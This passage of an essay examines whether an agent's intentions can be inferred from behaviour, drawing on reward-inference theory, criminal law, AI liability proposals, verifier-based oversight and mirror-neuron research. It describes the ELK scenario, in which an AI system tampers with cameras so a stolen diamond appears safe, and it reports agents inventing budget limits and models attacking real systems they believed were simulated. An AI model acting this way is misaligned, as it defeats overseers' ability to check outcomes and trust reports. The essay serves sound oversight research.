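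| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fixed rule: push |

Changing the situation doesn't separate the competent robot from the perverse one. If someone rewires the door so that it opens only when the robot waits, the competent robot will wait because waiting now has the highest value, and the perverse robot will wait because waiting has the lowest. Any change that reverses one calculation also reverses the other, so the two robots behave alike in every environment. Under the test by intervention, both would count as intending to open the door.

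These two robots may not really differ. An engineer who opened up the perverse one would find a low number stored for the open door and an instruction to choose the action with the lowest number. Engineers often build controllers like this and call the numbers costs, and nobody thinks the controllers want the opposite of what they do. Unless something else marks the stored number as a want, the two robots seem to differ only in notation.

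A difference in wants behind the same behaviour is easier to believe in when the agent is a person. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A drug that strengthened her self-control would make her stop, but it would not make a contented smoker stop. So the two smokers' different wants can lead them to act differently, but revealing this may require changing the smoker and not just her situation.

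This matters to anyone who wants a machine to work out what people want and then act for them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to a machine that knows nothing about the planner. They show that whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible one.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same evidence, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. If the shortest program for the competent robot's planner and reward is 10,000 characters long, a program for the perverse robot needs only a few more characters, to reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. A preference for simplicity therefore barely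 distinguishes a robot that wants the door open from one that wants it shut.

The indifferent robot is also a simple explanation. Given any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, a short program can run the planner to get the policy and then attach a reward of zero. A few more lines produce a robot that gets a reward of 1 whenever it follows the policy and always takes the action with the largest immediate reward. A third degenerate explanation changes that reward to −1 and has the robot always take the action with the smallest immediate reward. None of the three can be much more complex than the simplest explanation that fits.

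These results depend partly on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number are short to write, as they are in ordinary programming languages.

They also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. One of their reasons is that a reasonable account of a person has to include the size of all her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and the same person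 sometimes judges it differently on different occasions. The conjecture is plausible for humans but less so for a simple robot, whose behaviour might have a reasonable explanation as short as any other. Even then, the perverse explanation would be about as short.

People agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions beyond simplicity about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and compare the need for them to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. But their theorems cover only what can be learned from a policy. Knowing how a robot was built might give someone good grounds for an assumption about its planner that she could never get from watching it.

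### A preference or a false belief

Evans and colleagues study a less extreme version of the problem, in which the agent is fairly sensible but may have false beliefs or give in to temptation. A simulated person walks through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. The short route to the Vegetarian Cafe passes a doughnut shop, but he takes a longer route, past a noodle shop that is closed, and eats at the cafe.

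He may have wanted the cafe all along and avoided the short route because he knew that the doughnuts would tempt him. Or he may have wanted noodles, falsely believed that the noodle shop was open, and settled for the cafe. Both explanations fit every step he took. Similarly, if a robot pushes the door when someone is on the other side, it may want to hurt her, or it may want to get through and believe that the corridor is empty.

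Evans and colleagues model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an agent divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the agent is. With k = 1, the agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 now, and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so the agent prefers to wait the extra day. It will change its mind when the thirtieth day arrives. Only some of the simulated agents foresee such reversals and plan around them.

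The researchers used Bayes' rule to infer preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error together. If the walker strongly believed the noodle shop was open, his route was best explained by a strong liking for noodles. If he didn't believe it was open, they could infer nothing from the route about how much he liked noodles.

Human judges recognised the same ambiguity. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations of this route or of another in which the walker ended up at the doughnut shop. They knew that he had accurate information and had already seen him choose the cafe twice. They rated explanations about resisting or giving in to temptation highest. In another experiment, 40 people saw the longer route without that background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in this experiment. People's views of what the walker was doing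 therefore depended on what they assumed he knew.

The experiments compare the model with human judgement, not with the known wants of a real agent. The agreement is also modest in places. When a walker chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once, the model gave a 59% probability that he preferred the cafe. Of 50 judges, 54% thought he did, but the margin of error was seven percentage points, so an even split is possible.

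Seeing more of the walker's behaviour would help. An observer could show him a sign saying that the noodle shop was closed and see whether he still went the long way. But her conclusion would depend on assuming, as Evans and colleagues do, that he chooses in one of a few familiar ways. Armstrong and Mindermann say that every such inference needs an assumption of this kind.

### Predicting an agent in a new situation

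In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer could predict about an agent's behaviour somewhere new if she knew what it wants, that it chooses well, and that it understands its usual surroundings. They describe the agent's world model as a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that determine each variable from other variables and from hidden factors. The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to this model, with utility measured from 0 to 1.

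They call an agent *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for the results of each decision there. This is a strong assumption, but they suggest it might be reasonable for an agent trained by trial and error in that environment. The observer can see the agent's decisions, their results and its utility. An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if there is at least one decision that the observer can rule out under every model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one.

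Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment A and treatment B. It has the exact success rate of each in its current patients, who fall into five equally common types. Only two of the five types naturally have a certain level of blood pressure. The system must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

| | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
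|---|---|---|
| **Current data: the two types at that level** | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| **Current data: the other three types** | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| **Everyone on the second drug, first model** | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Everyone on the second drug, second model** | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Both models fit the current data perfectly, but they predict different outcomes for the other three types if a drug changed their blood pressure. The data don't cover that case. A system with the first model would choose B, and a system with the second would choose A.

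Theorem 1 states exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. In the simplest case, where the agent has no further information about the patient, she can exclude decision d* if, for some other decision d,

q(d) × m(d) > q(d\*) × m(d\*) + 1 − q(d\*)

Here q is how often the new condition already occurred under a decision, and m is the average utility when it did. The left side is the worst that d could do, assuming it fails for everyone the data don't cover. The right side is the best that d* could do, assuming it succeeds for all of them. In the example, the worst case for B is 0.4 and the best case for A is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The worst case for A is 0.2 and the best case for B is 1. Both differences are negative (−0.4 and −0.8), so she can't exclude either treatment.

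The formula implies that, if the decision doesn't affect how often the condition occurs, she can rule something out only if the condition already occurred more than half the time. At 40%, no results would have been enough. At 90%, one treatment would have to do better than the other by more than about 0.11.

Suppose someone was behind the door in 1% of the robot's training runs, always a member of staff who heard the motor and stepped back. The robot's model might predict that everyone steps back, or that only people who recognise the sound do. Both predictions fit the training runs. The observer then places a visitor who doesn't recognise the motor behind the door. A robot that wants to avoid injuries will push if it has the first model and wait if it has the second. A push would be an honest mistake, but the observer could not have predicted it from the training runs.

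Bellot and colleagues say that their causal models are only a way of representing how the agent chooses, and are not claims about how it works inside. Dennett could accept this, because the uncertainty is only about unobserved behaviour. It would disappear if the observer knew the agent's whole policy, which she never does.

Theorem 2 supports the behavioural reply. If the agent is grounded in several environments, the observer can use the tightest limit any of them provides for each decision. Trials of the second drug, for example, could settle which treatment the medical system would choose. Knowing something about the causes, such as whether hidden factors affect both blood pressure and recovery, also helps.

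Less knowledge has the opposite effect. Theorem 3 shows that if the agent learns that something about a variable has changed, but not how, the observer can't exclude any decision, whatever she has seen. Data about the new situation restore some limits. If the system moves to older patients, 90% of whom have the relevant blood pressure, the worst case for B relative to A is −0.55, but for A relative to B it is still −1, the lowest possible value.

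The results also depend on knowing what the agent values. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system that has learned to aim at its own idea of health instead of the intended measure. If its idea agrees with the measure at least 90% of the time when the measure indicates health, the two lower limits fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's idea relates to the measure, both limits fall to −1 and she can't rule anything out.

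### Harm and fairness as the agent sees them

Bellot and colleagues ask whether behaviour can reveal what an agent believes about the harm and unfairness of its own decisions. They say in their introduction that it can't reveal either belief, but they treat harm and unfairness differently in their theorems.

One measure of perceived fairness compares how well the agent expects people in one group to do with how well it thinks the same people would have done in another group. Suppose that 70% of the patients in one group recover. Under the agent's model, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered in the other group, so the difference could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero. Nobody ever sees the same patient as a member of both groups, so an observer can't show from the agent's behaviour that it regards its decisions as unfair, or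 that it regards them as close to fair.

They say that an agent "intends" to be fair if it believes the difference is zero. In the terms used for the door, this belief is an expectation rather than an intention, since an agent could expect a fair result without aiming at it.

Perceived harm is easier to determine. By the paper's definition, a decision harms someone if she would have been better off under a default decision. In the medical example, treatment A works for 40% of current patients and treatment B for 60%. B might help all of the patients whom A would help, or none of them. So if A is the default, a grounded system that chooses B must believe that this choice harms between 0% and 40% of its patients.

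In the door example, the range can shrink to a single value. If nobody gets hurt when the robot waits, and 80% of people behind the door get hurt when it pushes, a grounded robot must believe that pushing harms 80% of them. This doesn't let the observer tell a knowing injury from an accident, because grounding assumes that the robot's expectations are correct, and in an accident they aren't.

### Situations nobody can stage

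Testing the agents above in more environments and with more interventions narrows the possibilities for most of them. It distinguishes the walker who wanted noodles from the one avoiding doughnuts, and it would show which model the medical system has. It would not distinguish the competent and perverse robots, but it is doubtful that they differ in any way that matters.

The most informative situations are often too dangerous to create. An engineer who wants to know whether the robot would push a door into a person will use a dummy. This works as well as testing with a person if the robot can't tell the two apart, because it then has to treat them alike. Otherwise, the test shows only what the robot does to dummies. A robot that wants to hurt people and a robot that only wants to get through might both push a dummy out of the way.

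So what the test shows depends on what the robot represents. The engineer can investigate this safely to some extent by putting people and dummies in front of the robot with the door locked and checking whether its behaviour ever differs between them. A difference would prove that the robot can tell them apart. If she found none, the robot might still be able to tell them apart but have had no reason to behave differently while the door was locked.

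She could also stage smaller harms, such as letting the door knock over a stack of boxes or touch someone's sleeve. A robot that avoids these will probably avoid breaking someone's arm, but only if it treats both as the same kind of harm, which is an assumption about its aims. Where she can't stage the dangerous case, she needs other evidence for such assumptions, such as how the robot's makers built and trained it or what they can read from its internal states.

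## The case for judging the effect and not the intention

The engineer with the dummies was looking for evidence about the robot's aims. According to the third position, she doesn't need any and should look at the corridor instead, because what happened there settles what the robot did. People already judge most machines this way. When a boiler bursts, investigators examine the damage and the valves without asking what the boiler intended.

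### Two systems that differ only in their surroundings

Suppose an engineer makes two copies of an AI model that can attack computer networks. She connects the first to a real company's network and the second to a simulation that answers every command exactly as the real network would. The two copies receive the same text, go through the same internal states and send the same commands. The first breaks into the company and destroys its customers' records, while the second changes some numbers on the engineer's own machine, which she can reset in a minute.

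In the door example, an observer who couldn't tell whether an injury was knowing or accidental might find out by looking inside the robot. Looking inside these two models wouldn't show which one committed the break-in, because every number in them matches, so someone would have to trace the cable to find out.

This form of argument comes from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), he imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and English speakers there call it "water". Putnam set the comparison in 1750, before chemists could tell the two liquids apart. A man on Earth called Oscar has a double on Twin Earth who matches him in every thought and feeling. When Oscar says "water" he refers to H₂O, and when his double says it he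 refers to XYZ. The two men are the same inside, so something outside a speaker must help determine what his words refer to. Strictly, the two Oscars couldn't be exact duplicates, because human bodies are mostly water, but two copies of a program avoid this problem.

Other philosophers extended the argument from words to thoughts. On that view, one of the two copies may represent a company and the other a program, although an engineer reading the copies' internal states would find no difference.

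The argument is easier to accept for acts than for words, because a computer break-in obviously requires somebody else's computer. But it shows only that outputs and internal states together don't settle what a system did, not that internal states are irrelevant. Anscombe's two pumpers have the same effects and different intentions. Effects can settle whether a robot injured someone, but not whether it attacked her. An overseer who judges by effects alone must also believe that this distinction doesn't matter for her purposes, and lawyers have argued for centuries about when it does.

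### How criminal law grades the same injury

The *Model Penal Code* is a set of criminal provisions that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, drafted for US legislatures to adopt. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters wanted legislatures to replace terms with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously", with four defined ones. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reviews the law of twenty-five states whose fault provisions show the Code's influence.

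The four grades are easiest to compare when a person, not a robot, pushes the door and hurts someone.

| Grade | What the Code requires about the injury | The person at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing it is the person's conscious object | Pushes to knock her down |
| Knowingly | The person is aware that it is practically certain | Pushes to get through, knowing the door will hit her |
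| Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Hears footsteps behind the door and pushes anyway |
| Negligently | The person should be aware of such a risk, but isn't | Shoves the door of a busy corridor without thinking |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do. The injury is the same in every row, but the person in the first row is the most culpable and the person in the last row is the least. The Code's "purposely" matches the narrow sense of intention, and its "knowingly" covers foreseen side effects.

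Under the Code, the effect is enough by itself only for offences of *absolute liability*, which are minor offences called violations and some offences in other statutes. For all other offences, the prosecution has to prove at least negligence.

The Code also covers people who are mistaken about their surroundings. Suppose a security tester breaks into a real bank while believing that she is on a practice machine. Her mistake is a defence if it rules out the mental state that the offence requires, so she isn't guilty of an offence that requires her to know the bank is real. A person counts as knowing a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless she actually believes that it is false. If the tester noticed signs that the bank might be real and carried on, she could still be guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness. If someone would have committed a different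 offence had the facts been as he supposed, his mistake doesn't excuse him, but it reduces the grade of his conviction to that of the other offence.

Courts can't observe mental states, so they infer them from conduct and circumstances. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap, saying he thought they were abandoned. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't be convicted for the taking alone, without proof of criminal intent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that, according to the same opinion, juries ordinarily infer intent from circumstantial evidence. It adds that courts take repeated conduct, and changes of method after a setback, as signs of purpose. If someone deliberately avoids finding out a fact, courts may treat them as knowing it.

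In other areas of law, a person's inner state matters less. US tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, treats people as intending a harm if they act knowing that it is substantially certain to result. In contract law, a private intention may not matter at all. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a court enforced a man's agreement to sell his farm, although he said he had signed it as a joke, because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable buyer to take him seriously.

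### Objective standards for machines

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that where liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by replacing employees with AI programs, because current programs don't have intentions in the way people do. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, courts instead require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program.

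Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law considers people's mental states. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state can't convict someone of making threats unless he had some understanding that his words were threatening, because it feared that people would otherwise censor themselves. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't hold back out of fear of a lawsuit, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

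One of their examples is a language model that lists invented crimes when asked what crimes someone has committed. They compare the model to a badly designed product, though others might compare it to a careless journalist. The model's makers would have to choose training material with reasonable care, filter out defamatory content, test the model and keep updating it. A warning to users would not make up for careless design.

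Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen as well as on the effect, so the investigation moves from the program's state of mind to what its makers should have known. The owner of a door robot that injures someone is liable if a reasonable owner would have fitted a camera. The makers could argue that the cause of the harm was too novel or obscure for anyone to have foreseen it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence and autonomous AI agents, argues that accepting this defense would misplace responsibility.

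Gervais and Nay think Ayres and Balkin give up on intention too quickly, because legal intent has always been a tool for allocating responsibility. Courts attribute it to corporations, which have no minds, by combining what different employees knew. Gervais and Nay would therefore ask whether a court should treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They suggest considering how independently the system acts, whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and whether it works in a high-risk setting or with vulnerable people.

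A system's independence and persistence are evidence about how it selects its actions. Its opacity and the vulnerability of its users may be good reasons to hold someone responsible, but they aren't evidence that the system has any particular aim. Gervais and Nay accept this, since they say their factors justify attributing intent but don't establish it as a fact about the system. The same system could therefore count as acting "intentionally" in a tort case but not in a criminal one.

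They support the first two factors with experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a working web server while the environment broke the agent's tools, file permissions and configuration. In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal. In another, pairs of agents negotiated a hundred software licences and sometimes invented budget limits that their instructions hadn't mentioned. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, designed and ran these experiments and did the first evaluation with minimal human steering, so they need repeating. The experiments also leave out the most informative intervention, which by Ward and colleagues' test would be to tell the agent that a working server already exists and see whether it stops.

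Both proposals hold people and companies responsible for what AI systems do, so they would usually lead to the same defendants. They differ over how much the prosecution or plaintiff must prove about those defendants. Suppose a company sells door robots without realising that they push into crowds, when a reasonable company would have realised. Ayres and Balkin would find it liable even where the law normally requires recklessness. Gervais and Nay keep the recklessness requirement in criminal cases, so the company must have known of the risk or deliberately avoided learning about it. They also reject criminal guilt for the machine itself, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. Ayres and Balkin's standard makes more sense for compensation, because the injured person needs treatment whether or not the company knew of the risk. Ayres and Balkin set aside the liberty argument for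 programs, but it still applies to the people who run them when the penalty is prison.

### An overseer with its own world model

Engineers would like to predict a system's effects, rather than examine them afterwards as a court does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes that an overseer keep a world model separate from anything inside the AI system. The overseer also needs a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

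An overseer needs a world model to check rules about outcomes, such as never striking a person, and not only rules about outputs, such as a maximum torque for the robot's arm. Before each push, her model would predict what the door will hit, and the verifier would block the push if the probability of an injury was too high. She does not need to understand the robot to do this. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the guarantee holds even if the AI system remains uninterpretable.

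Dalrymple and colleagues compare judging a system by its effects with judging it by its beliefs. Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the overseer would need a very detailed model of it. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but she would then need to model the chatbot well enough to extract its beliefs reliably. Dalrymple and colleagues consider that difficult for a system whose workings nobody can read.

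The guarantee is only as good as the overseer's model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps according to the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance of an error at each step is one in a thousand, the guaranteed chance of completing a thousand steps without an error is only about 37%. Raising that to 99% would require cutting the chance of an error at each step to about one in a hundred thousand.

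People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, so they suggest listing the things a person might do and requiring the plan to be safe for each. The person behind the door might stand still, step back or step forward, and the robot could push only if none of these would lead to an injury. But if the list were long enough, the robot could never push.

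Critics may object that the world is too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last reply is weaker, because an AI system might predict the world well without anyone being able to build a model that people can check. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists verifiable models of this kind as a research direction and calls them "challenging to construct".

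The simulation pair shows that the overseer's model has to correctly represent whether a target is real or simulated. If that model wrongly represents a company's server as a practice machine, the verifier will approve the attack. Some AI models have made this mistake and attacked real systems they described as simulated, so an overseer that relied on the same description would not have helped.

### Permission

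Worden's *AI and World Models* (draft, January 2026) argues that an overseer's model must go beyond the physical world to cover the social and mental worlds, because many harms occur there. He starts from the claim that nobody can safely extrapolate from tests of a large neural network. He compares such a network to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if the program gets 120 products right, we have no reason to trust the next one. He concludes that something outside the network, with a theory that engineers can understand, must be able to veto its outputs.

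The veto is useful only if the outer system can predict harm. Physics gives precise predictions within known limits, but theories of society have vague limits and often imply that people are unpredictable. Worden calls modelling the social world "a daunting research challenge". He suggests using broad probability distributions over what people might do, which would make the outer system veto more actions.

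Permission is one example of the problem. A tester logs in to a company's server, copies a file and leaves. If the company hired her to do it, this is a security test, and if it didn't, it is a break-in. The outputs and the immediate changes to the server are the same in both cases. The difference is an agreement, perhaps a signed letter in somebody's desk. Likewise, whether someone who walks through a door is entering or trespassing can depend on what the owner said that morning. An overseer who wants to judge what happened in the world can therefore ignore the agent's mind, but she has to know about agreements and sometimes about what other people, such as the owner, meant by them.

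### The diamond in the vault

The third position assumes that the overseer can find out what the effects were. She usually learns about them through sensors, and a system that acts on the world can also act on the sensors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, locks and other machinery. A *predictor* inside the system uses the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

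Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it on its pedestal. The two videos look the same, so people approve both. This can happen without any wish to deceive, because the search finds plans that score well on video. Cifuentes's example of a goal that refers only to observations has the same weakness.

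One remedy is to add more sensors, including cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but don't want to depend on it, because a more capable system may find a plan that fools every sensor. The risk depends on what the system can alter. The door robot can't alter a camera at the far end of the corridor, and anybody can walk down and look. An AI system that administers a company's network could alter the logs of its own actions.

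*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes using what the predictor has already worked out. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because someone has tampered with the camera, it must somehow represent the tampering. The paper suggests training a *reporter*, an extra part that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the right answers for simple cases, where any tampering is obvious, and hope that the reporter will also answer truthfully in hard ones.

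Two reporters would pass this training. One translates what the predictor represents into terms that people use. The other reports what a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple cases, people's beliefs are correct and the answers match. When a thief has fooled the camera in a way that nobody could notice, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the other reporter answers that it is safe. If people made any mistakes in the training answers, training would even favour the reporter that repeats those mistakes. This is again a problem of underdetermination, this time in a system that people built to learn about effects.

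In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year on telling whether a diamond is really in a vault or only appears to be. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, was still addressing that problem. This question is narrower than asking what a system intends, because it concerns a fact about the vault. But where the vault's sensors can't be trusted, someone who wants to judge only by effects may have to look inside the system.

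### Harm that has already happened, and the next push

Inspecting effects works well when people can undo them. An engineer can let a robot try a door a hundred times and repair the hinges afterwards. If a mistake kills someone, inspection comes too late to prevent the harm. An overseer can check predicted effects before the system acts, but this relies on the overseer's model being right about rare events that nobody wants to stage as a test.

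Criminal law doesn't always require harm. Under the Code, recklessly endangering someone is an offence even if nobody gets hurt, and so is a failed attempt to commit a crime. Gervais and Nay suggest similar offences for people who release AI systems without adequate controls. These offences depend on risks and aims, since there may be no harmful effect to judge.

Effects are also a poor guide to what a system will do next. Suppose two robots each injure a person, one because it didn't detect her and the other because it detected her and pushed to knock her down. A better sensor should make the first robot safer, but it might help the second hit people more accurately. An engineer who knew only about the injuries couldn't tell which repair each robot needed.

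The top right case in the door table is worse. The robot predicts that it will strike a person, pushes the door anyway and finds the corridor empty. An overseer who judged only effects would see an ordinary door opening and leave the robot in service. A court could convict a human who did the same thing in order to hurt someone, because an attempt can be a crime even when the facts made success impossible.

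## What a movement shows about its purpose, in people and in robots

The door robot runs a fixed sequence of motor commands, so its push shows nothing about its aim. A person plans each reach as she makes it, and her purpose may affect the speed of her hand or the spread of her fingers. If so, an observer who saw only her hand could still learn something about what she was trying to do.

### Jekyll, Hyde and mirror neurons

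In their 2005 paper *The motor theory of social cognition*, the philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod imagined a man whose hand movements would not reveal his purpose. As Dr Jekyll, a renowned surgeon, he removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients. As Mr Hyde, a sadist, he makes exactly the same hand movements on victims who are paralysed but awake. Jacob (2008), in *What do mirror neurons contribute to human social cognition?*, says that the man has the same *motor intention*, the command that guides his hand, both times. But Jekyll wants the patient to recover, while Hyde wants to enjoy the victim's pain. The external state differs too, since only the patient has had an anaesthetic. An observer could tell which operation she was watching by checking the drugs, but not by watching only the scalpel.

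The case is an objection to a theory about *mirror neurons*, brain cells first found in macaque monkeys that fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it watches someone else do so. In 1998, Vittorio Gallese and Alvin Goldman suggested that these cells let an observer rehearse a movement she sees and infer the intention behind it. Jacob and Jeannerod reply that rehearsal is neither sufficient nor necessary for inferring the intention. Someone who rehearsed the surgeon's grip perfectly would recover only the motor command, which Jekyll and Hyde share. People also see intentions in movements they could never rehearse, as when adults watching circles and triangles move around a screen describe them as chasing, attacking or comforting one another.

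A brain-imaging experiment seemed to support the mirror theory. In *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues (2005) scanned 23 people while they watched three kinds of film clip. The first kind showed a hand grasping a cup against an empty background. The second showed only a teapot, a mug, cookies and other objects, arranged as if before or after tea. The third showed the hand grasping the cup in these two settings, so that it seemed to be picking up the cup either to drink or to clear it away. The hand took the cup by the handle and around the body equally often in each setting.

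An area of the right frontal cortex, where earlier studies had found mirror activity, responded more to the hand in a setting than to the hand alone or the objects alone. It also responded more when the setting suggested drinking than when it suggested clearing up (p < 0.003), but the two settings without a hand produced no reliable difference (p > 0.19). Iacoboni and colleagues conclude that the area registers both that someone grasps a cup and why.

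But the grips were the same in both settings, so the viewers must have learned the purpose from the objects on the table. The experiment therefore can't show that a movement reveals its purpose, and it fits Jacob and Jeannerod's view rather well. Jacob adds that the viewers may have worked out the intention from the objects first, which may have caused the extra activity. He also points out that they recognised the intention to clear up as easily as the intention to drink, even though the area responded more to drinking. He thinks mirror neurons compute which movement would suit an intention the observer has already identified in some other way.

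An experiment on monkeys by Fogassi and colleagues has the same weakness. About two thirds of the mirror neurons they recorded responded differently to a grasp depending on whether the experimenter was going to eat the food or put it in a container, but the monkeys could see whether there was a container. In *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding*, Hickok goes further than Jacob. He argues that no evidence from monkeys directly tests whether mirror neurons are the basis of understanding actions, and that the evidence from humans counts strongly against the idea.

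### Would Jekyll and Hyde really move alike?

Mirror neurons can't extract information about purpose from a movement that doesn't contain any. Jacob and Jeannerod stipulate that Jekyll and Hyde make the same movements. Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015), in *Intentions in the brain*, doubt that this would happen in real life. They claim that Dr Watson could tell Jekyll from Hyde by how each man reached for the scalpel, even in an operating theatre.

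The evidence comes from experiments in which people pick up the same object for different purposes. In the first of these, according to the review *The visible face of intention*, people grasped a disk and then either fitted it carefully into place or threw it. Their hands spent longer slowing down when they were going to fit it. In later work that Ansuini and colleagues describe, people about to pour from a bottle extended their middle and ring fingers more than people about to move it, throw it or pass it to someone. *Eating interrupted* (2014) cites a finding that people open their right hand less widely to pick up food they will eat than food they will put somewhere else. The left hand showed no such difference.

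In most of these experiments, the purpose affects the grasp because it determines what the hand has to do next. A grip that works well for throwing a bottle works badly for pouring from it. Jekyll and Hyde are about to make the same incision, so they have no reason to pick up the scalpel differently.

Other experiments are closer to their case. Sartori and colleagues filmed people reaching for an object to cooperate with a partner, to compete against an opponent, or on their own at a normal or fast speed. Viewers could tell the cooperative, competitive and solitary reaches apart, even when they saw only the arm. Manera and colleagues showed viewers only three points of light, on the wrist, thumb and index finger, and they could still tell social movements from individual ones. So a person's attitude to someone else can affect how she moves. Hyde's excitement might also show in his hand, but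 competing in a laboratory game is very different from cruelty.

### What the movement contains and what people notice

A movement can contain information that nobody watching it picks up. Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, measured the information in a movement separately from what observers picked up. They asked 17 people to reach for a glass bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. Infrared cameras tracked 20 markers on each hand, and the researchers calculated 16 features of the movement, such as wrist height, at ten points during the reach. A statistical classifier used these features to sort the grasps by purpose. New groups of people then watched videos of the reaches that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle, and guessed whether the person was going to drink or pour.

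| Who judged | Which grasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | Recorded movements | 92.3% correct |
| 18 observers | 100 typical of their purpose | Score of 0.608, where 0.5 is guessing |
| 17 observers | All 256 in one half of the recordings | 51.9% correct, no better than guessing |
| 17 observers | 100 from the other half, chosen as the easiest to read | 67.7% correct |

The score of 0.608 takes the observers' confidence into account. It means that, given one drinking grasp and one pouring grasp, they would favor the correct labeling about 61% of the time.

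Cavallo and colleagues also worked out which features the observers relied on. One of the most important was wrist height late in the reach. People were more likely to guess "drink" if the wrist was more than about 14 centimetres above the table. A model built from such rules predicted which grasps people would judge correctly. People seem to use a few rules that work for typical grasps but mislead them about others. This explains why they did well on the clips chosen to suit those rules and no better than chance on the unselected ones.

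Naish, Reader and colleagues (2013), in *To eat or not to eat?*, had already found a gap of this kind. They tracked people's movements and the electrical activity of their forearm muscles as they picked something up to eat it or to place it elsewhere. The two reaches differed before the hand arrived; for example, the hand reached peak acceleration earlier when the person was going to eat. But observers who watched clips of the reaches couldn't predict which action would follow until after the grasp was complete. Ansuini and colleagues object that Naish and colleagues didn't use the measurements to choose their clips, so the particular reaches people watched may not have differed. This objection was fair at the time but is weaker now, because Cavallo and colleagues did measure their movements and observers still failed on the unselected set.

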